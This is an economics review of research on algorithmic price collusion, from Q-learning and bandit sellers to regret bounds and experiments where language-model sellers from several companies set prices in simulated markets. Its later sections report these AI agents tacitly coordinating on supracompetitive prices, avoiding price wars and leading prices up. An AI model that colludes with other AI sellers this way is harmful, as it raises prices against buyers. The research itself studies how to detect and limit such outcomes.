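*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a folk theorem for learning. If players are patient enough, some equilibrium with a finite memory comes as close as desired to any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its rivals could hold it to by choosing fixed actions. This equilibrium can be made *strict*, meaning that any deviation causes a loss. If Q-learning players start with tables close enough to the correct ones for this equilibrium, and their learning steps are small enough, then with a probability as close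 to 1 as desired, their greedy choices match the equilibrium in every round.

Strictness leaves a gap between the estimate for the right action and the estimates for all others, so small errors do not change which estimate is highest. The theorem covers nearly competitive outcomes as well as highly collusive ones, but it does not establish which of them sellers are likely to reach from an arbitrary starting point.

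### Speed and identical settings

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how Q-learning works in these experiments and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The published version argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. At the δ of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues use, profit 100 rounds from now has a weight of 0.6%. A seller that discounted the future this much would give almost no weight to profit after 850,000 rounds, a typical time to convergence in their simulations. If each round lasted an hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years.

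Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but pointed out that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete. Firms could also train their programs in simulations before using them. To test whether such training would carry over to a new opponent, the researchers paired trained sellers that had not trained against each other. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a seller had learned applied only to its original opponent. But the new pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

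Faster algorithms reduce the delay further. Frick explains that visiting each of the 3,375 cells 20 times takes at least 67,500 rounds, and that sellers can't learn to collude while their rivals choose prices at random, because a random rival does not punish deviations. The sellers then need many more rounds of mostly greedy play. Frick instead used *soft actor-critic* algorithms, in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses the price. What such a seller learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices, and it explores more where it is less certain. It maximises average profit, so it needs no discount factor.

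These sellers could converge to high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years if a round lasts an hour. This is much faster than Q-learning but still slow for a firm that has to learn in a live market. Effective punishment emerged in only 36% of simulations. Frick's results also add to the argument about forgone payoffs, because they show that updating many estimates together was not enough to prevent high prices. Soft actor-critic sellers update many estimates at once, as synchronous learners do, but they extrapolate from experience instead of calculating what other prices would have earned.

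Den Boer and colleagues' other main objection is that the experiments make competitors use the same algorithm, starting at the same time with the same settings and the same set of prices. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. A firm would have reason to abandon the arrangement, because the first alternative pricing rule den Boer and colleagues tried did better than Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues had found little room to exploit their sellers after learning ended, but had left open whether a rival could exploit them while they were still learning.

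Later simulations support this objection. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) gave Q-learning sellers different settings and found it difficult to get them all to earn supracompetitive profits. Deng and colleagues compared Q-learning with two methods based on neural networks, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation. In several two-seller markets, these methods generally produced prices closer to the Nash level than Q-learning did, and they quickly outperformed Q-learning sellers that had already been trained. High prices were even less likely when the two newer methods competed with each other. Frick's sellers also used neural networks but sometimes learned to collude, so the outcome seems to depend more on the particular algorithm than on how sophisticated it is.

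Sellers that learn independently may still be able to reach high prices when their settings differ. Grondin and colleagues restored high prices by giving their sellers a second objective and having them model their rivals' behaviour directly. They also point out that competitors would share the same settings if they all used a trained program from one supplier. Den Boer and colleagues regard matching algorithms as a sign of a cartel agreement, but in that case the algorithms could match because each firm separately decided to buy the same product.

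## Learning sellers in markets of more than two

Most of the Q-learning experiments described so far had two sellers. Learning gets much harder in larger markets because with 15 possible prices, each extra seller makes the Q-table 15 times as large. The table grows from 3,375 cells for two sellers to about 50,000 for three, 760,000 for four and 8.6 trillion for ten.

Calvano and colleagues tested markets with up to four sellers. The average collusion index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of this fall probably reflects less thorough exploration, since sellers reduced their random choices at the same rate in larger markets, where there was far more to explore. When they reduced them more slowly, the index for three sellers rose to nearly 0.75. Sellers in the larger markets still punished price cuts, generally for longer and more harshly than pairs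 did.

### A benchmark that moves

Adding sellers changes both ends of the index's scale, so the index can fall without sellers getting closer to the Nash price. In the logit market that Calvano and colleagues use, each new seller brings a new product. The Nash price falls, while the joint-monopoly price rises because buyers have more reason to buy something. The table shows what the reported indices imply under the logit formulas if all sellers charge the same price.

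| Sellers | Nash price | Joint-monopoly price | Collusion index | Implied price | Profit as a multiple of Nash profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 1.82 |

The implied price stays about 0.3 above the Nash price in all three markets. Buyers pay less when there are four sellers, but only because the Nash price is lower. Four sellers gain more from their learned behaviour than two do, relative to what they would earn by competing.

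In Cournot markets, the Nash margin also shrinks towards zero as the number of sellers grows. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, simulated markets of two to six Q-learning sellers. Output was well below the Nash level in every case, though usually not as low as under joint monopoly. The sellers tracked only their own last output and their rivals' total output, so their Q-tables did not grow with the number of sellers. Punishment can't explain these results, since sellers without memory, which cannot punish rivals, cut output even further.

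### Deep Q-networks with up to ten sellers

A *deep Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network, which makes larger markets manageable. The network takes the last round's prices as input and estimates the value of each price the seller could charge next. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, put two to ten of these sellers into the logit market for 100,000 rounds. The index was 0.63 with two sellers, 0.30 with three and below 0.20 with four. Collusion disappeared with seven or more. Larger networks and up to five times as many rounds did not significantly increase collusion.

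Giving each network only the average, lowest and highest of the last round's prices helped more, raising the index to 0.57 with three sellers, 0.36 with four and 0.27 with five. The index still approached zero in larger markets. Hettich suggests that the summary removes noise from small price fluctuations. This input is also closer to what a seller with hundreds of rivals might track. The lowest price reveals a cut by any one seller, however many there are, but not who made it.

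In *Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies*, Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2024) found much more collusion in small markets using another version of the same algorithm. Their index was 0.96 with two sellers and close to 1 with three. With four sellers the results varied widely, with about 20% of runs ending near the Nash price and about 10% near the monopoly price. With five, most runs ended near the Nash price, and fewer than 10% had an index above 0.25. When they varied the learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded, the average index for five sellers always stayed below 0.2.

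The gap between 0.30 and nearly 1 for three sellers shows how much these levels depend on the details of an algorithm. One difference is that Hettich's networks learned from random samples of past rounds, while those of Dawid and colleagues normally learned only from the latest round. When Dawid and colleagues switched to random samples, most four-seller runs had an index below 0.3. The two studies' results are much closer for larger markets, where collusion had largely disappeared with five to seven sellers.

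The number of sellers may matter less than how many of them are learning at once. Hettich added a third seller that matched the lowest price of the previous round, and the two learning sellers reached an index of 0.73, no lower than they did alone. Unlike another learner, a seller with a fixed rule does not keep changing the problem for its rivals. But the rule in this test was accommodating, because it followed price rises as well as cuts. A seller that always charged the Nash price would be more like the stubborn firms that undermine collusion in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory.

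### Three sellers, human and artificial

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used a market where the competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4, whether there are two sellers or three. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and sixty simulated buyers each purchase one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 4. Pairs of Q-learning sellers reached an average market price of 3.97, and groups of three reached 2.26. On an index where 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 is the monopoly price, these averages are 0.99 and 0.42.

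Human participants played the same game three times, with different opponents each time. By the third game, pairs charged an average price of 2.84 and groups of three charged 2.40. Adding a third seller therefore lowered the price by 1.72 in the algorithmic markets but by only 0.44 among experienced people. Three algorithms were no better at colluding than three people who had learned the game. The algorithms' figure may also somewhat overstate how well they collude, since Werner chose learning settings that had produced a particularly successful seller. Across the full range of settings, 53% of the algorithms in three-seller markets learned to charge the Nash price.

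Werner's experiments also show why a third seller can weaken a punishment strategy. The algorithm that played against people had learned to charge 4 after a round in which everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1, and nearly always charged 1 otherwise. A person can exploit this by charging 3 whenever the algorithms return to 4, and then charging 1 while they punish. Against one algorithm, this earns an average of 105 per round, compared with 120 from always charging 4. Against two algorithms, it earns 100, compared with 80. When all sellers charge 4, a third seller reduces each one's share of the buyers, but a seller that undercuts the others still gets all of them.

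In mixed markets, the price averaged over all three games was 1.32 with two people and one algorithm and 2.48 with one person and two algorithms, compared with 1.86 with three people. When two people faced one algorithm, they mostly failed to coordinate with each other on any strategy other than charging 1.

### Bandit learners

Bichler and colleagues tested simpler programs, called *bandit algorithms*, that learn only from the profit each price has brought in. The programs keep no record of rivals' prices, so they can't learn to punish particular price cuts. In the linear-demand market used for the larger tests, the Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80 for any number of sellers, so a falling index does mean a falling price.

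Of the four main algorithms, only a version of *upper confidence bound* (UCB) produced clearly supracompetitive prices. UCB takes each price's average profit so far, adds a bonus for prices it has seldom tried, and picks the price with the highest total. When all sellers used UCB, prices fell as the number of sellers grew, but with ten sellers they were still above the Nash price. The other three algorithms stayed near the Nash price in markets of every size. Hansen, Misra and Pai had earlier found that UCB sellers come to test prices in step when their profits contain little random noise, which resembles the spontaneous coupling described in the previous section.

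The following table sets these results beside the others. It gives average indices where the studies report them or where Werner's prices imply them.

| Study | Algorithm | Two sellers | Three | Four | Five | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Hettich | Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Hettich | Deep Q-network, all prices | 0.63 | 0.30 | Below 0.20 | Below 0.20 | No collusion from seven |
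| Hettich | Deep Q-network, price summary | Above 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Below 0.20, approaching 0 |
| Dawid and colleagues | Deep Q-network | 0.96 | Near 1 | Varies widely | Near 0 | – |
| Werner | Q-learning | 0.99 | 0.42 | – | – | – |
| Waltman and Kaymak | Q-learning, Cournot | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 with six |
| Bichler and colleagues | UCB | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 with ten |

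Bichler and colleagues also mixed UCB sellers with sellers that used Exp3, an algorithm that chooses a price more often the better that price has performed. With ten sellers, prices were above the competitive level only if a majority used UCB. So prices depended on the share of sellers using similar algorithms as well as on the number of sellers.

Their largest simulation had 24 learners, one for each product in a model of the American breakfast cereal market. The products belonged to five firms, and in the main version each learner tried to maximise its firm's total profit. With Exp3, prices jumped at the start and then declined steadily, though much more slowly in one city than in another. With Thompson sampling, which chooses prices using random guesses drawn from its beliefs about how profitable each price is, about half the runs in one city ended with high prices. When each learner instead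 tried to maximise only its own product's profit, prices soon became competitive.

Bichler and colleagues suspect that the high prices result from slow learning, because each learner's profits are noisy when so many prices are changing. Such noise can thus slow sellers in learning to compete, even though it also prevents them from learning to collude.

### Two kinds of regret

Simulations cover a few algorithms at a time, but some theorems cover every algorithm that meets a performance standard. The usual standard is *regret*. Let π*ₜ*(*p*) be the profit that price *p* would have earned in round *t*, given what the rivals charged in that round, and let *pₜ* be the price the seller actually charged. Its *external regret* after *T* rounds is

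max over *p* of Σ [π*ₜ*(*p*) − π*ₜ*(*pₜ*)]

A seller's *regret* over *T* rounds is how much more it would have earned by charging the best single price in hindsight. Under a *no-regret algorithm*, regret per round goes to zero as *T* grows, however the rivals behave.

*Swap regret* allows a more flexible comparison. It considers every rule φ that replaces each price the seller charged with some other price, or leaves it alone:

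max over φ of Σ [π*ₜ*(φ(*pₜ*)) − π*ₜ*(*pₜ*)]

Suppose that the cheapest seller gets the only sale in each round, costs are zero and prices are multiples of 0.1. A rival charges 1 in half the rounds and 0.5 in the other half. The seller charges 0.9 when the rival charges 1, and 0.6 when the rival charges 0.5, which earns it 0.45 per round on average. No fixed price would have earned more, so it has no external regret. But if it had charged 0.4 every time it charged 0.6, it would have earned an extra 0.2 per round on average, so its swap regret is 0.2 per round.

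Both measures hold the rivals' prices fixed, so they leave out any punishment for undercutting. Two sellers that stay at the monopoly price to avoid a price war have regret every round, because undercutting would have earned more in that round. If both used no-regret algorithms, they could not charge that price forever.

Learning sellers could keep the average price high by varying their prices in a correlated way, but this becomes harder with more sellers. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, credit Nadav and Piliouras with showing that when all sellers of identical goods use no-regret strategies, the market price approaches the competitive price as the number of sellers grows. If the sellers have no swap regret, the outcome is fully competitive even in small markets.

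Bichler and colleagues prove a related result for *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose a price whose average performance has been clearly worse than another's. In symmetric markets with all-or-nothing, linear or logit demand, these algorithms converge to prices at or next to the Nash price, for any number of sellers. The theorem does not specify how long this takes. In their two-seller simulations, a mean-based version of Exp3 took noticeably longer than an algorithm that was given what every price would have earned.

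### When one seller switches to a no-regret rule

Collina and colleagues study what happens when most sellers use strategies that support high prices and one seller stops doing so. They think of this seller as a person who sets prices by hand instead of using an AI agent, but the mathematics applies to any no-regret seller.

In the model, *N* sellers with no costs compete for one sale per round. The seller with the lowest price wins the sale, and the highest possible price is 1. The sellers start with strategies that form an equilibrium of the repeated game, perhaps one in which threats keep the price at 1. One seller then switches to a no-regret rule, while the others keep their original strategies.

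A simplified version of the argument ignores errors that vanish when play is long and the price grid is fine. Let *c* be the switcher's average profit after the switch, and let *S*(*p*) be the share of rounds in which all its rivals charge more than *p*. If the switcher had always charged *p*, it would have won the sale in those rounds and earned at least *pS*(*p*) on average. Having no regret, it must already earn that much, so *S*(*p*) ≤ *c*/*p*. The average of the rivals' lowest price is the area under *S*, which gives

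∫₀¹ *S*(*p*) d*p* ≤ *c* + ∫*c*¹ (*c*/*p*) d*p* = *c*(1 + ln(1/*c*))

where the second integral runs from *c* to 1. The market price is the lowest price that anyone charges, so its average can't exceed this either.

A no-regret seller therefore secures a share of revenue that does not shrink as rivals are added. If the market price averages 0.5, *c* must be at least 0.187, or 37% of all revenue, whether there are ten rivals or ten thousand. But in an equilibrium no seller can gain by changing its strategy, so the switcher can't earn more than it did before. Since the sellers' profits add up to at most 1, the seller that earned least had at most 1/*N*. If this seller switches, the market price can be at most

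(1 + ln *N*)/*N*

This is 5.6% of the maximum price for a hundred sellers and 0.8% for a thousand.

Collina and colleagues prove the bound, up to a constant factor, for any seller that earned no more than the median profit. With a hundred sellers, a seller in the lower half earned at most 1/51 of the total profit, because at least 50 others earned at least as much. The simplified argument then gives a limit of 9.7%.

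The price need not fall to zero after a defection. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the price is almost exactly (1 + ln *N*)/*N* after any seller defects. Only one designated rival punishes the defector, by drawing random prices that make every price between 1/*N* and 1 about equally profitable for the defector. This punishment is just severe enough to deter defection, and the defector ends up charging close to the maximum.

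If *M* sellers switch, the result no longer depends on *N* or on the other sellers' strategies. Let *P* be the average market price, which is also the sellers' total revenue per round. At least one of the *M* switchers earns no more than *P*/*M*, and substituting this for *c* gives

*P* ≤ (*P*/*M*)(1 + ln(*M*/*P*))

which rearranges to *P* ≤ *M*/*e*^(*M*−1). The limit is 74% of the maximum price with two switchers, 41% with three, 9% with five and 0.12% with ten. Two no-regret sellers are therefore a poor guide to ten.

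### Where the bound fails

The bound for one switcher can fail if the seller that switches was earning the most. Collina and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which one seller charges just under 1 and makes every sale, while threats keep the others at 1. If this seller switches to a no-regret rule, it behaves much the same as before and the price stays high.

The more important exception is that the other sellers may adapt, whereas the theorem assumes they keep the strategies they chose before the switch. If they can form a new equilibrium that takes the no-regret seller into account, the price can stay close to 1 for any *N*, because they no longer have to hold down that seller's profit to deter it from switching. For example, they can all charge 1 and let the no-regret seller make the sales at a slightly lower price. This is possible in theory, but in a large market it requires hundreds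 of sellers to give up nearly all their sales to one rival.

Pricing programs that keep learning could adapt in less extreme ways. When Bichler and colleagues replaced one UCB seller in a group with a seller using a different bandit algorithm, prices fell, but the remaining UCB sellers still kept them above the Nash level. The products in that market were also imperfect substitutes, so the replacement seller could not take all its rivals' customers.

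The bound also assumes that every seller can serve the whole market. Suppose each seller can supply at most twice its equal share of demand. The switcher would then earn at least 2*pS*(*p*)/*N* by always charging *p*. If it earned at most 1/*N* before, the same argument gives *S*(*p*) ≤ 1/(2*p*), and the average of the rivals' lowest price can be as high as (1 + ln 2)/2, or 85% of the maximum. This limit does not depend on the number of sellers. One no-regret seller therefore threatens collusion in a large market only if it can supply much more than its equal share of demand.

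### From ten sellers to thousands

The simulations give fairly good reason to doubt that thousands of independent learners would discover how to punish one another. Deep Q-networks mostly stopped colluding once there were five to seven of them, and the theory of repeated games suggests that punishment becomes even harder when each seller is less visible. There is less evidence about high prices that do not depend on punishment. Ten identical UCB sellers still priced above the Nash level, and the 24 learners in the cereal market sometimes kept prices high for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Neither result is enough to predict what a thousand copies of the same program would do.

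In a large market, sellers' profits can rise by a large proportion even when the index is low. In the Cournot example with a thousand sellers and *a* − *c* = 1, an index of 0.01 would raise the margin only from 0.0010 to 0.0035, which buyers would hardly notice, but each seller's profit would be about 3.5 times the Nash level. If a simulated index is reported only as "almost zero", readers could therefore miss this gain and the sellers' reason to keep using the program.

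## Markets of language-model sellers

The sellers in the last two sections begin with no knowledge of markets, and many of them need thousands of rounds to find profitable prices. A firm can avoid this delay by setting prices with a *large language model*, a program trained to predict text in an enormous body of writing and then to follow instructions. That writing includes plenty about prices and competition, so the model can choose plausible prices from the start.

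### How the seller works

Most experiments with language-model sellers follow the design in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Before each round, the software running the market sends the model a *prompt*, which is text containing instructions and data. The prompt tells the model to maximise long-run profit and gives its unit cost and a rough price ceiling. For each of the last 100 rounds, it also lists all sellers' prices and the model's own sales and profits. It leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the rival is also a program. The model explains its reasoning and then sets a price.

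A language model keeps no memory between requests, so Fish and colleagues have it write two notes each round, one on its plans and one on what it has learned about the market. The software copies both notes into the next prompt. Because the model's parameters stay fixed, everything it learns in the market is in the price record and the notes.

Simulations with language-model sellers are slow. A full run of 1,000 rounds takes two to three days of computing in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025). Studies of these sellers therefore use far fewer runs than studies of Q-learning, often between five and twenty for each condition.

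### Two sellers and two prompts

Fish and colleagues used the two-seller logit market from the Q-learning experiments, where the static Nash price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.92. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds with one of two prompts. The "profit prompt" repeated that the seller should not undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

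Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the sellers captured about 55% of the extra profit available from joint monopoly. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the joint-monopoly price, and total profits were close to the maximum.

When Fish and colleagues asked sellers with the profit prompt whether a lower price usually sells more, they consistently answered yes, so the undercutting prompt did not give the model new information about demand. Its wording seems to have changed what the sellers focused on. Wording had a similar effect in auctions between two bidders. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with a prompt that stressed the benefit of paying less, compared with 0.6% with a prompt that stressed the chance of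 winning.

Telling the sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones left the average price almost unchanged, at 1.685, although in economic theory impatient sellers should find collusion harder. When one seller had the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both kept their prices above the Nash level, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A firm whose rival uses the profit prompt may therefore do better with the undercutting prompt.

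In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, but the sellers captured only 43% of the extra profit. Two sellers both charging a steady 1.79 would have captured almost 90%, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, over time or from run to run.

### Fear of price wars

The sellers' notes sometimes mention a wish to avoid price wars, but a model's written reasons need not be the cause of its choices. To test whether these reasons affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, deleted its other note and asked for a new price. Over about 3,000 such trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers deleted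 the other note in both tests, so the deletion cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that fear of price wars contributes to high prices, but the effect is small compared with the joint-monopoly margin of 0.92. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mention a price war. Fish and colleagues suspect that the concern often influences the sellers without appearing in their notes, because the inserted warning raised prices less for sellers with the profit prompt, as if they were already cautious.

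It is less clear whether the sellers would have punished each other for cutting prices. When a rival charged ten cents less than usual, a seller with the profit prompt charged about one cent less in the next round, and the response then faded. The logit formulas imply that, near the joint-monopoly price, a seller gains about five times as much from a small one-round price cut as it loses from this response. The estimated response is an average over ordinary price movements, so it could miss a harsher reaction to a large cut. But a seller that expects a price war may keep its price high even if its rival would never start one.

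### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in the same logit market, using a fairly small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They prompted each seller to use a discount factor of 0.95. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds at the latest.

They report prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, all these percentages take the two-seller Nash price of 1.47 as the competitive level, and the Nash price falls as sellers are added. The table instead compares each price with the benchmarks that the logit formulas give for that number of sellers.

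| Sellers | Price | Reported rise above 1.47 | Nash price for this number | Rise above that price | Share of the gap between Nash and joint-monopoly prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

On this measure, three sellers reached the joint-monopoly price exactly, and five were still well above the Nash price. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price that any of them charged in the final round, so their average price was probably higher. Keppo and colleagues conclude that five sellers did not sustain collusion because their prices never settled, not because they fell to a competitive level. Even so, collusion clearly became harder with more sellers. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to settle, three took 208 and four took 542.

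*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found high prices among five sellers that choose quantities. The GPT-4 sellers also decided how much to invest in reducing their costs. With two equal firms, the average price ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash price across nine runs. With five firms, whose Nash market shares were 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, prices averaged 12–32% above the Nash price in three runs.

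In the five-firm market, the four larger firms held back output, while the smallest produced more than its Nash quantity and earned more than twice its Nash profit. Firms outside a cartel benefit in the same way. All five firms ran on the same model, so the model's behaviour depended on the size of the firm it managed.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the larger firms were colluding rather than simply failing to optimise. GPT-4 found the Nash quantity when its rival always produced that quantity or always chose its best response to the previous round. The sellers' close-to-optimal investments, which they also cite, are weaker evidence, because the best investment was nearly always the largest one allowed, whereas the best output depends on what rivals do. The price returned almost to the Nash level when best-response programs replaced the two largest firms, which together had 60% of the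 market.

Sellers were less successful at keeping prices high in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). Five language-model sellers traded lots of metal with five language-model buyers. Each lot was worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers, and the competitive price was $90. When sellers could not message one another, their asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten of 30 rounds. The average trade price was $87.71, compared with $90.52 when they could communicate, though the confidence intervals overlap. Prices may have been lower in this experiment because the buyers could hold out for a better offer, while buyers in the other experiments follow a demand formula.

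### Unequal goals and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues also tested whether differences between two sellers make collusion harder. When they told one seller to care only about the current round, the price was 10% above the Nash level instead of 22%. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the price was 7% above. In a typical run, the seller with less data stayed at 1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to lead the price up, so the rival undercut it at 1.55.

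A language model and a Q-learning seller never settled on a stable price. The lower of their two prices ended 2% above the Nash level if the Q-learning seller had stopped learning, and 8% above if it was still learning. Pairing language models of different sizes had almost no effect on prices. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model reached a price 21% above the Nash level, but they took more than twice as long as two copies of the larger model.

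When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, unequal patience lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00. They count this as weaker collusion. The lower price helped buyers, but it also brought the sellers close to their maximum joint profit, because 2.31 is far above the joint-monopoly price. Two sellers that both charge 2.31 in this market earn 0.24 each, barely more than the Nash profit of 0.22, while two that both charge 2.00 earn 0.33 each.

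### Models from different companies

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gave every seller the same goal and the same data and varied only the model. In each run, four sellers competed in the logit market for 200 rounds. The models were the cheapest current versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee tested each model against copies of itself, each pair of models with two sellers per model, and all four models together, and ran each of these eleven combinations 20 times. The Nash price was 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price was 2.05.

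| Sellers | Average collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
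| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

When all the sellers in a market used the same model, they captured between 0% and 79% of the extra profit available from joint monopoly. The GPT sellers captured none of it because in 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted far above the joint-monopoly price and drove buyers away.

Mixing models did not by itself make markets more competitive. The average index was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the same-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-company markets with Gemini had a higher index than the average of their models' same-model markets, while those that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT had a lower one. No two-company result remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. The market with one model from each company was more clearly competitive,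 with half its runs ending near the Nash level.

Lee traces these patterns to the models' opening prices and to how soon they stopped reacting. Gemini opened at 3.00 every time and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped adjusting. From then on, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Prices therefore tended to stay where they were, usually at a higher level if Gemini was present.

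Gemini's high prices mainly helped its rivals. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and had a collusion index of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged an average of 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. Across the two-company markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini led prices up but earned the least of the three models that sustained collusion. Lee compares Gemini to the members of a price-leading cartel and its rivals to firms outside the cartel.

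Keppo and colleagues recommend diversity among pricing algorithms as a protection against collusion, whereas Lee finds that diversity alone makes little difference. They differ partly because Keppo and colleagues changed sellers' goals, the information they could see or how they learned. An impatient seller has less reason to support a high price, and a seller without price data is less able to do so. Their test with models of different sizes was the closest to Lee's comparison and gave a result similar to Lee's.

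The two studies also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues began with two copies of a model that colluded readily, so almost any replacement was likely to lower the price. Lee compared each mixture with the average of the models in it, some of which hardly colluded. In both studies, a seller that kept changing its price could stop the market from settling. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study of two-seller Cournot markets, in which models from different companies colluded about as much as copies of the same model.

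### What the seller sees

The same language model can produce high or low prices depending on how firms set it up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of sellers using Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller and the Nash price is close to cost. Some pairs saw a full record of past prices and set a new price every round. They kept prices high, leaving buyers 15% of the total gains from trade. Other pairs saw only a summary of how their own past prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds, they assigned probabilities to a range of prices, and software used these to draw a price each round. Competition between these sellers lowered prices, and buyers received 95% of the gains.

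To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the logit market. Prices stayed near the joint-monopoly level when the models chose probabilities instead of a single price. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full record with a summary cut the rise above the Nash price by roughly half, and doing both reduced it further. Results varied widely across the five runs of each version. Nearly all of the models' notes discussed the rival when the model saw a full record that included the rival's prices, but very few did when it saw only a summary of its own results.

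Hiding prices did not always restore competition. In one run, a seller that saw only its own results competed against one that saw the full record and often charged close to the maximum. The first seller learned from its sales that high prices still worked. It usually charged slightly less than its rival and took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. As in Lee's experiment, the seller that kept prices high earned less than the one that slightly undercut it.

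Firms may have good reason to adopt language-model sellers even when these sellers don't raise prices. The version given only summaries earned 71–72% of total profit against each of four conventional learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. The version given the full record did badly against an algorithm that could calculate what every price would have earned. That algorithm priced just below the language model and earned 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The language model stopped charging its high price after about 200 rounds.

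### Larger markets and stronger models

None of these markets had more than six sellers, and prices did not fall steadily as sellers were added. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, with cost at 0.10, three sellers with the full price record ended at an average market price of 0.26, while four reached the maximum of 0.36 and stayed there. Three-seller markets that mixed sellers with full records and sellers with summaries ended close to the Nash price. One run of each kind is not enough to separate the effect of the number of sellers from chance.

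Most of the models were also old, small or cheap. Lee's sellers did almost no reasoning, and Lee warns that larger models may behave differently. The more capable GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra faced only one rival at a time. Two GPT-5.6 Terra sellers with different kinds of price history shared the profit equally at the maximum price when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the price stayed high but one seller took 96% of the profit. These too were single runs, but they suggest that better reasoning could make sellers quicker to exploit a high price that others are supporting.

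In a market with a thousand sellers, a full record of 100 rounds would contain 100,000 prices, so a firm would probably give its model a summary instead. Summaries tended to lower prices in the two-seller tests. A small seller would also have little reason to fear that undercutting would start a price war, since its rivals would hardly notice. If the smallest firm in Deshpande and Jacobson's market is a guide, a small seller might expand.

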